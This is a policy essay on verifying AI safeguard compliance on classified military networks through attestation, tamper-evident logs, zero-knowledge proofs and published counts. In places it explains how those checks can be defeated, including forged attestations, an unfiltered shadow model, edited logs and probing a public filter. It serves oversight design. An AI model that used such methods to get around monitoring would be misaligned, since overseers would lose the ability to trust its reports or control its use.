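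An analyst on a classified network would have more to lose. Analysts who told an evaluator about a programme that the evaluator had no need to know about could lose their clearance and career, and possibly face a criminal trial. In the example, the fingerprints would show that the threshold had changed, but only someone who worked there could warn the team that analysts had moved their most sensitive searches to another system. The agreement that admits the evaluators should therefore list the subjects that staff may discuss with them, let staff speak without a supervisor present, and treat those conversations as protected disclosures, like a complaint to an inspector general.

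## Could compliance be proved without revealing the use?

A government could let outsiders check which software runs on a classified network, and whether anyone has altered its records, without showing them a single prompt. OpenAI bases its claim to "independently verify" its red lines on classifiers it runs itself, so the public has nothing to check. Three technical methods could change that, though no public document shows anyone using them for AI safeguards on a classified network. A serious limit of all three is that proving a filter ran doesn't prove that it recognises a prohibited use.

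| Method | What it proves | Whom outsiders must still trust | Known use on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A machine started with the approved model, filter and settings | The chip maker, whoever has custody of the machine, and the evaluator who approved the configuration | None for AI safeguards |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has deleted or changed an entry since a given date | The software that writes the entries and the cleared auditor who checks them | Some protection of logs is likely, but there is no public example for AI prompts |
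| Zero-knowledge proof | A specified calculation gave a specified result | Whoever approved the model and wrote the statement to be proved | None for AI models |

### Attestation

An attestation is a hardware-signed statement about the software running on that hardware. In the invented evaluation, for example, the filter should block any request with a risk score above 0.7. Once evaluators have approved that configuration, they can publish its fingerprint, which is computed with a hash function. The function works in only one direction, so nobody can recover the configuration files from the fingerprint.

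When the machine on the classified network starts, a protected part of its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. It then signs the fingerprint and a random number the outsider has just supplied, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number shows that the signature is new. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If an administrator has raised the threshold to 0.9, the fingerprints will differ. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry the random number in and the signed report out, but the report is short enough for a security officer to inspect easily.

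In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for AI agents on Amazon's cloud. They simulated attacks by altering the filter's code in ten trials, the signed report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer. But the agent's main model and its safety classifier both ran on outside services, so the hardware could verify the program that called the classifier but not the classifier itself. A classified system would have a similar gap if its filter read the threshold from a database after startup, since the fingerprint covers only what the hardware measured.

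The weak point on a classified network is physical custody. Jin and colleagues trusted Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee for its H100 AI chip. The Pentagon and its contractors control the buildings, so they could attempt such an attack. In October 2025 university researchers demonstrated one, called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel servers and forge attestations. Still, forging an attestation would be deliberate fraud and would probably take several people. Attestation is much better at catching an administrator's quiet change than a cover-up by the whole department.

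It also covers only the machines that take part. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors may learn too little from one chip's output, because advanced models run on many chips. A unit could also run a second, unfiltered copy of the model on a machine the outsiders don't know about.

The technology is partly ready. Since 2024, Apple's devices have sent certain AI requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged in April that attestation on AI chips needed more research before regulators could rely on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI, two large services for running models, offered customers attested answers.

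In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early design in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine whose measurements match. On a military network, this would resemble the remote shut-off the Pentagon fears, so a version that reports a mismatch but lets the model keep running would be easier to accept.

### Tamper-evident logs

Attestation doesn't record what anyone asked, so an auditor still needs logs, and the people who keep them may have reasons to edit them. A tamper-evident log makes later editing visible by linking each entry to the one before. In this invented example the codes are much shorter than real ones:

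| Entry | Content | Code of the previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, analyst A, request flagged | None | 3f8a |
| 2 | 09:20, administrator raises threshold to 0.9 | 3f8a | c41d |
| 3 | 09:31, analyst A, request passed | c41d | 7be2 |

Each entry's code is a hash of its content and the previous code. Suppose the administrator deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains entry 2's code, c41d, but the entry now before it is entry 1, whose code is 3f8a, so the auditor can see that something is missing. The administrator could rewrite entry 3 to contain 3f8a, but that would change entry 3's own code, which was 7be2.

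The auditor can catch this second trick only by knowing that the last code used to be 7be2. The software therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as the inspector general. The code could be public if each entry includes a random number that stops outsiders from testing guesses about the entry's content. Surety, a company that certifies when documents existed, began printing codes of this kind in The New York Times in 1995.

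A related structure, the hash tree, lets an auditor confirm a single entry without reading the others. In a log of a million entries, the check takes about 20 extra codes. An inspector general could show a committee one suspicious request and prove that it came from the original log, while keeping the rest secret.

The method can't reveal a request that the software never recorded, like the eight test requests that went missing in the invented evaluation. It also can't restore a deleted entry, although proof of deletion would give investigators a reason to ask Palantir or Amazon for its records.

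The Pentagon might accept such a log because it could keep the log itself. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that the state should own the records of its military AI, including the model version, prompts, rules triggered and human interventions, because they worry about suppliers gaining influence over military decisions. Their paper is conceptual and promotes their own design, but state ownership would suit this log because the linked codes would stop the owner from altering past entries unnoticed.

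US security standards already call for cryptographic protection of audit records on the most sensitive federal systems, so some classified networks probably have part of this. It is unclear whether any of them protects records of AI prompts this way or sends codes to an outside overseer.

### The warhead precedent

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements. In nuclear disarmament, inspectors have to confirm that an object sent for dismantling is a real warhead without learning how the warhead works. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to this problem in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) and published a fuller version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), in Nature. Boaz Barak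 now works at OpenAI and wrote the March essay on its Pentagon deal.

Glaser and colleagues explain the method with marbles. Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is 37. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, which held 5,212 marbles each. Bob counts 5,249 in both. The bags must match, but Bob never knew the starting number, so he can infer practically nothing about the 37 from the total.

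If the bags didn't match, Alice could hide the mismatch only if she had rigged a pair of buckets and Bob happened to leave that pair until last. The chance of that is one in ten, and it falls to one in 1,000 if they run the whole procedure three times.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The country that owns the warhead preloads each detector with the inverse of the image a genuine warhead would produce. Inspectors then expose the detectors to neutrons passing through the object. If it is genuine, the image and its inverse add up to the same count everywhere, apart from random noise. If someone has removed plutonium, a pattern appears. Inspectors randomly choose which detectors go with which object, so the owner can't safely pair a fake warhead with a matching fake inverse.

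Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover. The matching arrangement produced a flat result. Three altered arrangements stood out clearly, while a fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was a borderline detection. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, used uranium plates and a circuit of about 500 simple parts that inspectors could X-ray. These tests support the physics, but none involved a warhead.

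The warhead method also still requires some trust. Glaser told Davinroy in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the host will insist on using its own electronics. The comparison is also useful only if the reference warhead is real, so Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose one from a deployed missile. For AI, the reference is the configuration that evaluators approve. By the same logic, they should test a copy taken from a live network of their choice, not one that the supplier has prepared.

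### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models

To prove something about an AI model, the supplier first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The prover then runs the model and turns the steps of the calculation into equations. The verifier checks these equations at random points, where a false step would almost certainly produce a mismatch. The verifier doesn't need the weights or the hardware to run the model.

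In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a committed model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that covers whole replies, including the random choices a model makes between words. The costs have become much more manageable:

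| System | Largest model tested | Cost of a proof | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | By default, checks only one token of a reply |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Not zero-knowledge |

The first figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older method on a model with only 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving a random sample of a model's layers, and reached 70 billion parameters in a single run.

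Sable's limit matters for secret models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. Sable also works only on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. For one model, this version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The Pentagon would have to use the provable version in its daily work, because a proof about one version wouldn't prove anything about the other.

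These systems mainly serve customers, who know their own prompts and want to know which model answered. Outsiders to a classified network need a proof that hides the prompts and answers but shows that the approved filter scored every request in a particular log and blocked every one above the threshold. Nothing in the mathematics rules this out, but no published system appears to do it.

Proving every request would be expensive. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving the 20 billion tokens of Maven's peak day would cost about $312,500 and occupy about 5,200 graphics processors around the clock. Proving a small filter would cost less than proving a 32-billion-parameter model, and hiding the prompts would cost more.

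Sampling is better. The network could give an auditor its log's latest code, and the auditor would then pick one request in 100 at random for proof. That would cut the cost to about $3,100. If the filter had skipped 500 requests, the sample would have about a 0.7% chance of missing them all.

Proofs could be useful sooner for testing government variants before delivery. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing its weights. Because the auditor chooses the questions after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to them. The main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. One possible test measures the probability a model assigns to a given refusal, so OpenAI could use this method to support a claim about its "Mission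 Models". *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a method that needs less computation, which runs the auditor's tests inside attested hardware and publishes the results, but it requires trusting the chip maker.

### Publishing counts

Much simpler disclosures would also help. The Pentagon could publish how many requests its filters flagged, how many flags a person reviewed, how often officials overrode a block, and how often anyone changed a threshold. These made-up figures show why the counts should appear together:

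| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3.0 million | 3.1 million |
| Flags | 3,000 | 900 |
| Flags a person reviewed | 2,700 | 850 |
| Blocks overridden | 40 | 12 |
| Threshold changes | 0 | 1 |

Because the threshold changed, the 70% drop in flags may reflect a less sensitive filter rather than less misuse, which a reader who saw only the flags could miss. The figures also show that reviewers were keeping up. They don't show whether the 12 overrides were justified, but they let a committee ask that specific question.

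The government's usual objection, known as the mosaic theory, is that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers it had funded. Published counts do carry this risk. If the Pentagon reported 900 flags across all its commands, and a committee reported 780 for every command except the one in the Middle East, anyone could work out that the Middle East command had 120. Weekly figures would be riskier, because a sudden rise in requests could warn an adversary of an operation.

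Most of this risk is avoidable. The Pentagon could publish quarterly totals after a six-month delay, with no breakdown by unit, and have one office compare each release with earlier ones. US law already lets companies report national security demands for customer data in ranges, some as wide as 1,000. Statisticians can also add random noise, as the Census Bureau did with the 2020 census. An error of about 20 hardly changes a total of 3,000 flags but could hide an operation that caused 15 of them. Officials have already disclosed Maven's peak daily use and monthly growth, so they evidently don't consider every total too sensitive to release.

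Reporting ranges or adding noise works badly for small counts, which matter most for red lines. A range of 0 to 99 confirmed breaches would hide whether there were none or dozens. The exact number should go to cleared overseers, and the public version could at least state whether it was zero.

The warhead inspections suggest a further rule, which is to choose the published figures in advance. In the test by Kowitt and colleagues, the circuit released only two counts, which the parties to a real treaty would choose beforehand. If Congress fixed the list of figures this way, the Pentagon couldn't later drop an embarrassing one, and security officers could study the risks of publishing the whole set. The public would still have to trust the totals, unless a cleared auditor recounted them from a tamper-evident log. A zero-knowledge proof could also verify the totals, and should take far less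 computation for counting entries than for running a language model.

### A valid proof about a weak filter

The safety classifier that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test. Had it checked 100 unsafe requests, the attestations would have been valid for all of them, including the 46 or so it missed. The test used toxic chat messages, so the figure doesn't apply to surveillance, where the wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is lawful. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. It also requires the filter's code to be public, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. Evaluators could avoid publishing a classified filter by approving its fingerprint in private, but people on the network could still probe it.

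Proofs work better for rules that a computer can check exactly. A contract could require a lawyer to sign an approval for every search for a named American, and a proof could then show that every search labelled as this type had a signed approval. The proof couldn't show that the lawyer was right to sign, and an analyst could avoid the rule by leaving off the label. A cleared auditor would still have to read a sample of the unlabelled searches.
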